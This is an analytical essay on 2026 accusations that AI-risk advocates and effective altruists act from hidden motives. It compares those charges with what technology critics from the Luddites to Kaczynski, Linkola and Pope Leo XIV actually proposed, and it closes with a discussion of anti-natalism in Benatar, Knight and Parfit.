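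Sankar opens with Coxon's resignation, then attacks the movement's ethics. Effective altruists rank every need on one scale, regardless of whose it is. He thinks this leads them to ask why one country or one species should come first, and why we should value our own children above the countless generations after them. He argues that people who reason this way have no particular loyalty to Americans and now want to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. He grants that the movement's institutions and donors disagree about a good deal, but says they are united in wanting to keep control of the future away from his readers.

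Sankar then compares AI-risk advocates to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into humanity's future and a right to force everyone else to comply. The advocates do claim to see a danger that most people have missed, but epidemiologists sometimes claim the same, and so does Sankar when he warns his readers about an unseen force. Lenin's party was dangerous because it ruled without consent. In January 1918 it shut down an elected assembly in which it held only about a quarter of the seats. Most AI-risk advocates are asking elected governments to pass laws, which voters can later overturn. Coxon argues that a few companies should not settle the matter by themselves, which is close to the opposite of a vanguard's position.

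The comparison applies more strongly to some people. A researcher who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and who helps build it because rivals would be less careful, is risking the lives of eight billion people who never agreed to it. Sankar could have written a strong essay about that, but it would have supported more public control over AI companies, and he was arguing against the people who ask for it.

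Sankar also uses the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who said he would give his fortune away to protect humanity from existential risk. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for stealing billions of dollars from his customers. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, draws the lesson that talk of effective altruism can mask self-interest. It certainly can, but one person's fraud is very weak evidence of the motives of a salaried researcher who resigns.

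### Goertzel on Coxon

Ben Goertzel attacked effective altruism from outside the administration. He has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) and was once research director at Yudkowsky's institute. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, published on 15 September, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon already feared AI when he took jobs at the companies, that he hoped to change them from inside, and that he then chose when to go public with a network behind him. Goertzel said the press had this backwards when it described a programmer who became frightened by what he was building and quit.

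As evidence, Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon is said to have received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the movement's largest donors. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel calls it "online gossip", although the programme did exist. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers service within the movement, has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from within. Coxon also told *Time* that he hoped to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

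If the history is right, Coxon's resignation tells us less about what the work is like, because he was already worried when he arrived. Many readers thought the work itself had frightened him. His main factual claim still stands, because it was about what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger confirmed it for at least one of them.

The history is also evidence that Coxon is sincere, since it suggests he held the fear before he had a platform or a salary from an AI company. Goertzel agrees that the fear "seems heartfelt" and says the plan to change companies from inside "isn't a stupid idea". He objects that Coxon did not present himself as a member of the movement, which is a fair complaint about disclosure.

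Goertzel has much less evidence that the movement orchestrated the resignation. He points to its timing and its audience, which he puts at more than a hundred million readers within a day. Coxon left about two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. He might have done so out of sincere urgency, or as a campaigner who knew that a sacrifice makes a better story, but greed would be a poor explanation.

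At the end of October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the *Stanford Review*, renewed the charge of orchestration. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown through political action committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations. Campaigns usually plan ahead and share donors. Evidence that this one did would show that it was organised, and perhaps that it should have been more open, but its members could still sincerely believe what they said.

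### The White House memo

In the week of 21 September, a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, attribute it to an unnamed political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. The memo portrays effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group that "built the AI-doom pipeline".

The adviser claims that the movement ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. Most effective altruists would agree that they care about these groups but deny that they rank them higher. They typically hold that a stranger's suffering counts as much as a neighbour's. They send money abroad because a dollar buys more health in a poor country, and some pay for shrimp welfare because improving the lives of very large numbers of shrimp costs little. The adviser is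 right that some Americans in need lose out, because a donor with a fixed budget who counts everyone equally will give most of it to people outside the United States. The line about future people comes closest to the truth, because some longtermists do think the huge number of people who might one day live should outweigh nearly every present concern.

The memo also lists things likely to alarm a conservative reader, including abortion, veganism and civil-rights-style protections for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo point out that the adviser does not directly tie any of these to Dario Amodei. The adviser also mentions Bankman-Fried but does not connect him to anything on the list.

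The adviser says that Dario and Daniela Amodei are among the people who "built" the effective altruist network, and that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that paid for AI safety work. The memo calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, ran Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, so the connection is real and close. However, Open Philanthropy also spent heavily on fighting malaria and on farm animal welfare, and calling Dario Amodei a founder of the movement is a stretch, because Ord and MacAskill started the pledge from which it grew.

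Anthropic's side consists largely of statements its people had already made. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write the principles for its Claude models, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, who also rejects the label, often talks about the benefits of AI. These statements address the label but not the family and funding ties. They also don't settle whether Dario Amodei is right about the danger, which he could be with or without those ties.

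### China, and what the accusations add

One reason the administration gave for opposing a slowdown was that the United States leads China in AI and would risk losing that lead if it accepted the safety movement's view of the world. Forlini adds a second worry, that a slowdown could sink a stock market lifted by AI shares. Both are claims about policy, and neither depends on whether effective altruists are honest. Researchers at the AI companies give a reason much like the first for continuing their work, which is that somebody less careful would get there first if they stopped.

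The argument about China is stronger against a slowdown by the United States alone than against an agreement that would also bind China. People disagree about whether China would sign such an agreement and whether inspectors could catch it cheating. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown as well.

Other statements from that month were claims about facts. "The robots will not be taking over" is a forecast, and Trump gave no technical reason for it in the posts or the phone call. Sacks is right that groups linked to effective altruism push for tougher AI rules, and he adds that they include former Biden officials. He also accuses them of something by calling them the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The name echoes President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex", which described generals and arms makers with a shared interest in military spending. Sacks is suggesting that these groups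 need fear of AI to keep going. To support that, he would have to show that they exaggerated the danger when their funding depended on it.

The remaining statements, about a hoax, a psyop, a vanguard and a dystopian creed, attribute motives to the advocates. The accusers' evidence was mostly the advocates' funding, friendships and timing, which would look much the same if the advocates were sincere.

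Others soon questioned the accusers' motives too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks for "less-than-pure" reasons, though he grants that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the warnings. Curi and Caputo have more direct evidence about the choice of target, from sources who told them that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil in an election season because of his politics and his focus on safety. That helps to explain why the campaign singled out Anthropic even though Musk and Altman had also asked for a slowdown. The officials may still be entirely sincere about China.

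## What do critics of technology actually want?

Andreessen and Thiel treat fear of AI as part of a longer campaign against technology. The best-known critics of technology published what they wanted, so readers can compare their demands with the accusations. Five questions cover most of the comparison: what is wrong, which technologies should go, who should decide, what should happen to living standards, and what should happen to population size. The last three correspond to the accusations about elite rule, growth and depopulation.

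### The Luddites

Stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames in March 1811. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired untrained workers and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They did not object to the frame itself, which their trade had used for two centuries, and they usually broke only those employers' frames. In January 1812 a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" claimed that a charter of Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

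The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to stop the shearing frame because it let a few men do the work of many. But they also proposed milder remedies, which the historian E. P. Thompson records in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). These included introducing the machines gradually while displaced men found other work, or taxing machine-dressed cloth at sixpence a yard and spending the money on the unemployed. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire also petitioned Parliament for a law to regulate their trade. A weakened bill passed the Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords.

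Parliament had already made frame-breaking a hanging offence when Luddites shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall, in April 1812. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. The last large attack came in 1816, when Luddites wrecked more than fifty machines at a lace factory in Loughborough.

Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* points out that the Luddites' machine-breaking was local and that they left no official creed. Their surviving letters are mostly about wages, prices and particular machines. They wanted to be better off, and they looked to Parliament and the old rules of their trade to protect them. Nobody has found a general Luddite theory of technology or a Luddite position on population size.

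### Technology that works as designed

The twentieth-century critics had a broader complaint. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) distinguishes two kinds of "technics", meaning tools together with the way people organise their use. Democratic technics is small in scale, and the farmer or craftsman stays in charge of it. Authoritarian technics began about five thousand years ago, when kings drilled thousands of labourers into what Mumford calls human machines. He thinks it has returned in the factory, the space rocket and the computer.

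People put up with the system because of what Mumford calls a "magnificent bribe". It offers everyone food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities only a few used to enjoy. In return, they must take everything it provides and ask for nothing else. He feared that democracy would not survive the bargain, and that the system's weapons might exterminate the human race.

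"Bribe" is a harsh word for some of these goods. Nearly one in five American children born around 1900 died before the age of five, and by 1964 fewer than one in thirty did. Mumford partly allows for this. He praises many of technology's products but says we can keep the "genuine advantages" only if we "cut the whole system back" far enough to leave people real alternatives. His examples are mild: walkable cities, skilled work in place of automatic recreation, and more say for mothers in childbirth. He would gladly give up quantity for choice, so someone who accused him of wanting less production would have a point, but it would be wrong to accuse him of wanting elite rule, because rule from the top is his main complaint. The essay doesn't discuss the size of the population.

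Jacques Ellul was gloomier. His book *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about "technique", his term for every method, in any field, that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient. Technique includes advertising, management and policing as well as engines. Ellul argued that once a more efficient method exists, people feel bound to adopt it, and the troubles it causes call for further techniques. Cars, for example, need traffic police, insurers and crash surgeons. *Neo Luddism*, an archived encyclopaedia article, quotes his summary: "The only thing that matters technically is yield, production."

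Ellul did not call for getting rid of any particular machine, and he offered no programme. He said he was making a diagnosis, so it is hard to accuse him of wanting a policy or to draw one from his work. In the foreword to the American edition, he listed what might prove him wrong, including a general war, intervention by God, or enough people recognising the threat and asserting their freedom.

Ellul discussed controlling births in a chapter on what scientists of his day predicted for the year 2000. Some predicted that governments would forbid natural reproduction and maintain a stable population of the best human types. Ellul was appalled. He thought that only a worldwide dictatorship could carry out such plans, and that the scientists preferred not to think about this. Thiel expects a world dictatorship to come from people who limit technology, whereas Ellul expected it to come from people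 who refuse to limit it.

None of the accusations fits the American media critic Neil Postman well. He worried about how technology affects thought. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), he argued that television had turned news, politics and religion into entertainment. In *Technopoly* (1992), he described a culture that lets its machines and experts settle what counts as knowledge. He wanted schools to teach the history of every subject, and citizens to ask what problem each invention solves and whose problem it is. He did not ask anyone to switch the machines off, and wrote that asking Americans to do so would be pointless.

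### Who chooses the tools

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest who ran a research centre in Mexico, came much closer to a programme. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argues that institutions pass two turning points. Medicine passed the first around 1913, when a trained doctor began to have a better than even chance of helping a patient with a standard disease. It passed the second in the mid-1950s, when treatment began to cause its own diseases, such as infections by drug-resistant microbes, and families lost the ability to look after their own sick. Cars followed the same path, saving time at first, until towns spread out to suit them and everyone had further to go.

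Illich wanted "convivial" tools, which anyone can use for their own purposes, as much or as little as they like. Using them requires no licence and doesn't stop others from doing the same. The telephone qualifies despite its advanced engineering. He thought motorway networks, powerful long-range transmitters, strip mines and compulsory school systems were destructive no matter who owned them. He would have kept some fast trains between cities, and perhaps television. He also warned against rejecting all machines as if they were "works of the devil".

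Illich wanted an end to industrial growth. He hoped that people in rich countries would choose a "voluntary though relative poverty", and degrowth authors now count him as a forerunner. He also wanted people to limit how many children they had, and wrote that a convivial society would require everyone to renounce "unlimited progeny, affluence, and power". Chen, in *Ivan Illich (1989) — Tools for Conviviality*, quotes another line about the need to "limit procreation, consumption, and waste". But Illich ruled out coercion. He said that no "despotic Leviathan" could force people to make these sacrifices, and that the limits had to come from politics rather than from experts.

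The book has worse passages for an accuser to quote. Illich scolded "humanitarian liberals" for feeding the starving, which he forecast would only "escalate starvation by 1985". The share of people in poor countries who went hungry fell over those years. He expected the change to a convivial society to be "violently painful for hungry Indians and for helpless New Yorkers", and he accepted that much pain on the strength of a theory. Although he distrusted despots, he thought that China under Mao might be the only existing government able to make the change. Yet on the same page as the starvation forecast, he also called the attempt to control population growth a dangerous illusion, and someone who mainly wanted fewer people is unlikely to have written that.

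The political scientist Langdon Winner thought that large technical systems shape people's lives as much as laws do, and that people should have a comparable say in them. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) he described a tomato-harvesting machine developed at the University of California. It cut costs, but only big farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about four thousand to about six hundred in roughly a decade, and some 32,000 jobs were lost. Winner objected that nobody had asked the people who would lose by it, though he did not think anyone had plotted the outcome. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he proposed that technologies should be easy to alter and understandable to non-experts, and should not make their users dependent. He also suggested disconnecting some systems for a while to learn how they affect people.

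In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, took up several of Winner's proposals and credited him. Her first principle is that neo-Luddites are "not anti-technology". She wanted people to design the technologies they use, and favoured solar, wind and water power under local control. But she also wanted to dismantle six groups of technologies (nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer), so a reader could reasonably doubt her first principle.

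The chemical group is the most serious case. Glendinning objected to synthetic chemicals that "re-pattern natural processes", which on a literal reading include nitrogen fertiliser, and that fertiliser helps grow food for nearly half the world's people. She preferred organic farming but didn't estimate how many people it could feed. If governments had followed the manifesto quickly, a great many people might have starved. Critics can make this powerful objection without claiming that she wanted people to starve, and nothing in the manifesto suggests that she did. She attacked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, because it had injured and killed women who used it.

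Glendinning claimed the Luddites as ancestors and described their revolt as a clash between two worldviews, *laissez-faire* capitalism and an older life of guilds and villages. The stocking-makers' demands were less philosophical than that, and her description is probably better evidence of her own motives than of theirs. Glendinning (2012), in *a book-blog mired in irony*, recalled that when she wrote the manifesto people knew life was "up a creek" but felt "more rooted in the face of it". She missed a kind of company that she thought computers and television had driven out.

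Others who called themselves neo-Luddites wanted less. Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, admired films, electricity and the science behind them, and thought a neo-Luddite could make such compromises. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stop the World* (1992), Jerry Mander, whom Glendinning cites on the subject of television, complained that technology had not delivered what had been promised for a century, including peace, universal health and economic equality. His complaint suggests that he wanted people to have those things.

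### The survival of the species

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, wrote about extinction decades before AI-risk advocates became well known. *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, argues that older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because nobody could do much harm to people a thousand years away. Because modern technology has changed that, Jonas concluded that we must act so that a genuinely human life can continue on earth. He therefore argued that when the stakes are that high, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one, and that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

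Jonas, then, believed that humanity has a duty to go on existing, which is the opposite of what philosophical anti-natalists believe. He did count rapid population growth among the dangers, and he expected that rich countries would have to consume less. He is most open to criticism on the question of who should decide. Jonas doubted that democracies could impose sacrifices on their voters for people not yet born. He considered whether a well-meaning autocracy might manage it better, and even whether its rulers might have to deceive the public. He did not welcome the idea, and he spent much of the book arguing against Marxist utopias, but he would not rule it out. Sankar's comparison with a vanguard that claims to know the future fits Jonas's discussion of autocracy better than it fits Jacob Coxon.

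The rule about gambling has a weakness that AI-risk advocates have inherited. If every course of action carries some chance of extinction, the rule forbids them all, and we must compare probabilities again. Even giving up a technology may be risky, because it may leave a country more exposed to one that keeps it.

Bill Joy combined this tradition with the fear of AI. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, describes reading a draft by Ray Kurzweil about humans merging with machines. One passage argued that people would either drift into complete dependence on intelligent machines or fall under the control of a small elite that owned them. Joy saw some merit in the passage before he learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, who had gravely injured a friend of Joy's with a bomb.

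Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. One self-copying robot can become millions, while a bomb goes off only once. He also thought people would need only knowledge to use these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants. Defensive shields seemed to him either impossible or as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against.

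The remaining option Joy saw was what he called relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He modeled this on the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 treaty that followed. States would agree to stop, and inspectors would check laboratories, companies and computer networks on a scale no treaty had yet attempted. Scientists would swear an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action, a loss Thiel later emphasized heavily.

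The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention weakens Bill Joy's case for relinquishment more than he acknowledged, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which appeared on the transhumanist site Extropy.org within weeks of Joy's essay, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

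Bill Joy insisted in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that he was not a Luddite, and the rest of the essay supports this. He had helped to build the software and chips of the computer age. He wrote that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life", and he welcomed rice engineered to contain vitamin A, provided its makers took care. He did suggest that we look for satisfaction beyond "the culture of perpetual economic growth", so the accusation that critics of technology oppose growth partly applies to him. The accusation that they want depopulation does not apply, since he wrote the essay to stop humans from dying out.

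### Two Christian critics

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth was an environmental campaigner for years before he joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" for the combination of money, state power and technology that he believes cuts people off from their places, their past and God. He recommends a kind of asceticism in which households and small communities choose to live more simply and decide for themselves what to refuse. Some people might give up only the smartphone, and others might leave the grid. He doesn't list devices for governments to ban.

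Kingsnorth would admit to disliking growth. He sets no target for the number of people, and his subtitle, *On the Unmaking of Humanity*, names what he wants to prevent. He suspects that something spiritually evil may be arriving through AI, while Thiel, who is also a Christian, is suspicious of the people who want to stop AI. Outsiders cannot test either suspicion.

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII responded to the factories of the nineteenth century by defending fair wages, trade unions and private property. He did not call for the factories to close. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name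 partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution.

The Vatican set out a position on AI in January 2025, under Pope Francis, in *Antiqua et Nova*. It describes technology as a fruit of the intelligence God gave to people, says it could bring benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and objects to a few companies holding so much power. It also says that researchers' fears for humanity's survival deserve serious attention. The Catholic Church forbids contraception and teaches that children are a gift, so a pope is unlikely to join any plot to reduce births.

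Thiel's worry about world government has more basis in the case of the Catholic Church. In 2009 Pope Benedict XVI, whom Thiel's essay on the Antichrist treats as an ally, called for a "true world political authority" to oversee the economy, disarmament and migration. Benedict wanted it to be bound by law and to leave to smaller bodies whatever they could do themselves. Thiel's explanation in Nashville, that Leo took up AI to be popular and to distract people from sexual abuse, fits poorly with the dates. Leo chose his name with AI in mind in his first days as pope, and his predecessor's staff had already published on it, so he was continuing something the Church had begun.

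### Kaczynski and Linkola

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs he mailed or planted over 17 years. In 1995 the *Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he promised to stop killing if a newspaper printed it. He argued that people need to struggle for goals that matter, such as food and safety, and that industrial society gives them substitute goals while controlling them ever more closely. He thought industrial society had to be destroyed entirely because its parts depend on each other too much for reform to work.

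Kaczynski had no interest in the public's consent. He wrote that determined minorities make history and that revolutionaries should not wait for a majority. The charge of wanting to control everyone else's choices fits him, although he hoped to destroy the technological system rather than run it.

Critics can fairly accuse Kaczynski of being willing to let vast numbers of people die, but not of aiming to reduce the population. Paragraph 204 of his manifesto begins, "Revolutionaries should have as many children as they can." He believed that children tend to share their parents' attitudes, whether through genes or upbringing, and he complained in the next paragraph that rebels who worried about overpopulation were leaving the world to people who accepted industry. He also thought the extra children were no cause for worry because world population would have to fall once industry was gone.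 In paragraph 167 he conceded that many people would die if the collapse was sudden, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology, but he still called for revolution.

In the passage that alarmed Joy, Kaczynski made a similar accusation himself. He imagined that an elite with intelligent machines might find everyone else useless, and might then exterminate them or use propaganda and biological techniques to reduce the birth rate until they died out.

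Some non-violent critics of technology have said they agree with parts of Kaczynski's manifesto. Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a history of the Luddites, said in 1995 that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", according to Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back*, though he also found the manifesto repetitive and badly argued. Kingsnorth has written that he found Kaczynski's arguments hard to dismiss. These statements show that both men share some of Kaczynski's criticisms of technology, but not whether they think killing in support of them can be justified.

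Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and ornithologist who died in 2020, fits the accusers' description. He believed that there were far too many humans and that they were destroying the rest of life. In the essays translated as *Can Life Prevail?* he called for an authoritarian state that would license births, abolish most modern transport and industry, and hold people to a very low standard of living. He compared the earth to a full lifeboat and praised those who would cut off the hands of the people clinging to its sides. In 1994 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he would press a button to kill himself if it meant millions of others would die too.

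Linkola stated all of these views openly, and he had few followers. An accuser who attributes them to someone else needs evidence from that person's own writing that goes beyond a shared dislike of motorways.

### Which accusations fit

| Writer | What is wrong | What should go | Who decides | Living standards | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Low pay, shoddy goods, lost trades | Particular frames and mills | Parliament and trade custom | Higher for workers | No known view |
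| Mumford | Central control through technology | Whatever leaves no alternative | Citizens and small groups | Less quantity, more choice | Not discussed in the essay |
| Ellul | Efficiency overrides other values | Nothing named | Individuals who resist | No programme | Against planned breeding |
| Illich | Tools that defeat their purpose | Motorways, strip mines, compulsory schools | Voters, not experts | Voluntary relative poverty | Restraint without force |
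| Jonas | Power to end human life | Gambles with survival | Unsure; considers autocracy | Lower in rich countries | Humanity must continue; rapid growth a danger |
| Winner | Technical choices without consent | Systems people cannot understand or alter | The people affected | No target | No target |
| Postman | Culture defers to machines | Nothing | Educated citizens | No target | No target |
| Glendinning | Technology destroys life and community | Six groups, including computers | The users | Less emphasis on possessions | No target |
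| Joy | Machines and organisms that copy themselves | The most dangerous research | States, by treaty | Doubts about endless growth | Prevent extinction |
| Kingsnorth | The Machine uproots people | Whatever each person refuses | Households and communities | Simpler by choice | No target |
| Leo XIV and recent Catholic teaching | Threats to dignity and work | Harmful uses | States and international bodies | Fair wages | Welcomes births |
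| Kaczynski | Loss of freedom and purpose | All modern industry | A revolutionary minority | Collapse | Expects a fall; wants rebels to have children |
| Linkola | Humans destroy other life | Most modern industry | An authoritarian state | Very low | Far fewer, by force |

The accusation about growth has the best support. Illich, Jonas, Kingsnorth, Kaczynski and Linkola all wanted or expected people in rich countries to consume less, and Mumford and Joy leaned that way. Most of them said so plainly, so their critics can argue about whether it would be a good idea without first proving a hidden motive.

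The charge of wanting depopulation fits Linkola completely. Illich wanted people to have fewer children by choice, and Jonas worried about population growth, both much milder positions. Kaczynski accepted mass death as a consequence of what he wanted. The others either don't discuss population size or want humanity to survive. Linkola and Kaczynski dismissed majority opinion, and Jonas wavered on elite rule, but Mumford, Illich, Winner and Glendinning objected that owners and experts already decide too much. None of the critics in the table wants machines to replace humans.

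### If the machine did as it was told

One way to tell these writers apart from AI-risk advocates is to imagine that researchers solve the alignment problem and a company builds a superintelligent AI that does exactly what its owners ask. The owners ask it to cure cancer and end poverty.

Many AI-risk advocates would be delighted to see powerful AI go well. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, published the same year, is about what people would do once technology had solved their practical problems. Both men fear an enormous loss if AI goes wrong, partly because they expect so much from it if it goes well.

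Mumford would see the same machine as the largest bribe yet. Kaczynski wrote that even kind rulers with such machines would reduce everyone else to "domestic animals". Postman would ask who had stopped thinking for themselves, and Kingsnorth would probably refuse to use it. A successful AI makes these critics' complaint more urgent. Some AI-risk advocates share part of it, since they also worry that a controllable AI could give a few people permanent power. But many AI-risk advocates would consider the danger mostly over if such an AI were built.

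The two groups can also want opposite policies. Illich's test favours tools that anyone can own and use for any purpose without asking permission. An AI model that people can download and run at home comes much closer to passing it than one kept in a company's data centre. Many AI-risk advocates think releasing the most capable models this way would be reckless, because nobody could take them back. Joy had the same fear about putting destructive knowledge within everyone's reach. People calling for an AI treaty might therefore oppose attempts to put Illich's ideas into practice.

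## Do people who warn about AI think fewer people should be born?

Elon Musk warned of "extinctionists," and Marc Andreessen put "depopulation" on his list of enemies. Some people do hold the view they were describing. The best-known anti-natalist, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argued against having children in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). But the philosophers who did most to make human extinction an academic subject start from the opposite view about people who do not yet exist.

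### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar compares two situations, one in which a person exists and one in which that person never does. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a reply to his critics, he restates the four judgements on which his main argument depends:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
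| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

Benatar thinks that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain. He thinks existing has no advantage when it comes to pleasure, because by "not bad" he means that the missing pleasure is no worse than the pleasure the person would have had. He therefore concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure a life contains, so even a long and delightful life with one toothache in it would have been a harm to the person who lived it.

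Most readers balk at the bottom right-hand cell. Benatar defends it with four beliefs he thinks we already hold. We have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy. It is strange to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having one who would suffer. Parents can regret having a child for the sake of that child if it suffers, but nobody can regret not having a happy child for that child's sake. We are sad about people suffering far away, but not about the happy people missing from uninhabited planets. Benatar says his asymmetry explains all four beliefs, while his critics' alternatives explain only some of them.

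He infers that having children is always wrong. In a summary quoted by For the Love of Wisdom, he also wrote that it would be better if humanity died out through having no new people. *The Most Disliked Argument in Philosophy* (Liszt, 2026) notes that he does not tell anyone to commit suicide, because a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing, and that he does not want the law to forbid births. He has a second, independent argument that most lives are much worse than the people living them suppose. He expected neither argument to have any effect on "baby-making".

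*Hooray for babies* (Spurrett, 2011) discusses the most natural objection to Benatar's argument, that many lives contain enough good to outweigh the pain. Benatar replies that this may help us judge existing lives but gives us no reason to start new ones.

Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four of Benatar's judgements but rejects his conclusion. Draper imagines Jane, whose life would contain some pain and much more pleasure. If Jane exists, her pleasure has value, and by that standard her life is better than no life. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value and only the pain she avoids counts, so by that standard never existing is better. Draper sees no good reason to prefer one standard to the other, and concludes that neither outcome is better. This is enough to reject the claim that Jane would be better off never existing, though it gives nobody a reason to create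 her.

### Extinction for the sake of nature

Les Knight, Musk's favourite example, wants the same outcome as Benatar, who thinks a birth harms the child. Knight's reason is that he thinks it harms the rest of life on earth, and he asks people to stop breeding so that other life can recover. His Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has the motto "May we live long and die out". In the movement's newsletter, *These EXIT Times*, Knight (1991) described how volunteers would know that they were succeeding. First the population growth rate would stop rising, perhaps early in the twenty-first century, though it had already peaked in the 1960s. Then the population would shrink each day, wildlife would return, and human life would become more valuable as people became rarer.

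In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch places such people in a larger group he calls "Anthropocene antihumanists", after a proposed name for the period in which humans have dominated the planet. In *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, an Atlantic essay drawn from the book, he describes their revulsion at what people have done to nature and their belief that we should welcome our own disappearance. By contrast, he says, ordinary environmentalists want to protect nature partly so that people can go on living in it. One of his clearest examples of an antihumanist is the philosopher Patricia MacCormack, whose *Ahuman Manifesto* calls for an end to human reproduction.

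Kirsch's other cases are less clear. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, in The New Atlantis, points out that some of these writers hope for the collapse of present civilisation rather than literal extinction. Kirsch's treatment of Paul Kingsnorth has this problem. In *New Human Sacrifice*, an interview in City Journal, Kirsch says that Kingsnorth wants humanity to disappear "at least in the form that it exists now", which is a wish about how people live, not how many children they have. Benatar doesn't fit the label neatly either, because his main argument would apply equally on a planet that people had never damaged.

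Kirsch's book also covers transhumanists, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two of the main writers on existential risk (the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential). He thinks both transhumanists and antihumanists look forward to a world without us, but that they differ on extinction. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar, he writes that Ord is "not an antihumanist", and he told City Journal that transhumanists would consider extinction a disaster because it would end the mind's attempt to understand the universe.

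Cooper (2023), in *A World Beyond Us*, thinks Kirsch still overstates the likeness, because people who believed that humans were hopelessly greedy and short-sighted would hardly trust them to design something better. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the symmetry false and argues that new forms of life need not remove the old ones, since bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved. This is a weak reason to be calm about AI, because humans have wiped out many less capable species. His better point is that extinction prevents every later choice, including the choice to stay as we are. Some transhumanists might accept AI in humanity's place, but that is different from wanting fewer births.

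### Parfit's two wars

The British philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a comparison that became a starting point for later writing on extinction. The EA Forum's entry on *Derek Parfit* gives the three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Everyone agrees that a war that kills 99 percent of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill the remaining 80 million as well. Parfit expected most people to say that the first difference is much greater. He disagreed because 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live on earth for another billion years. A war that killed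 everyone would prevent all of those lives.

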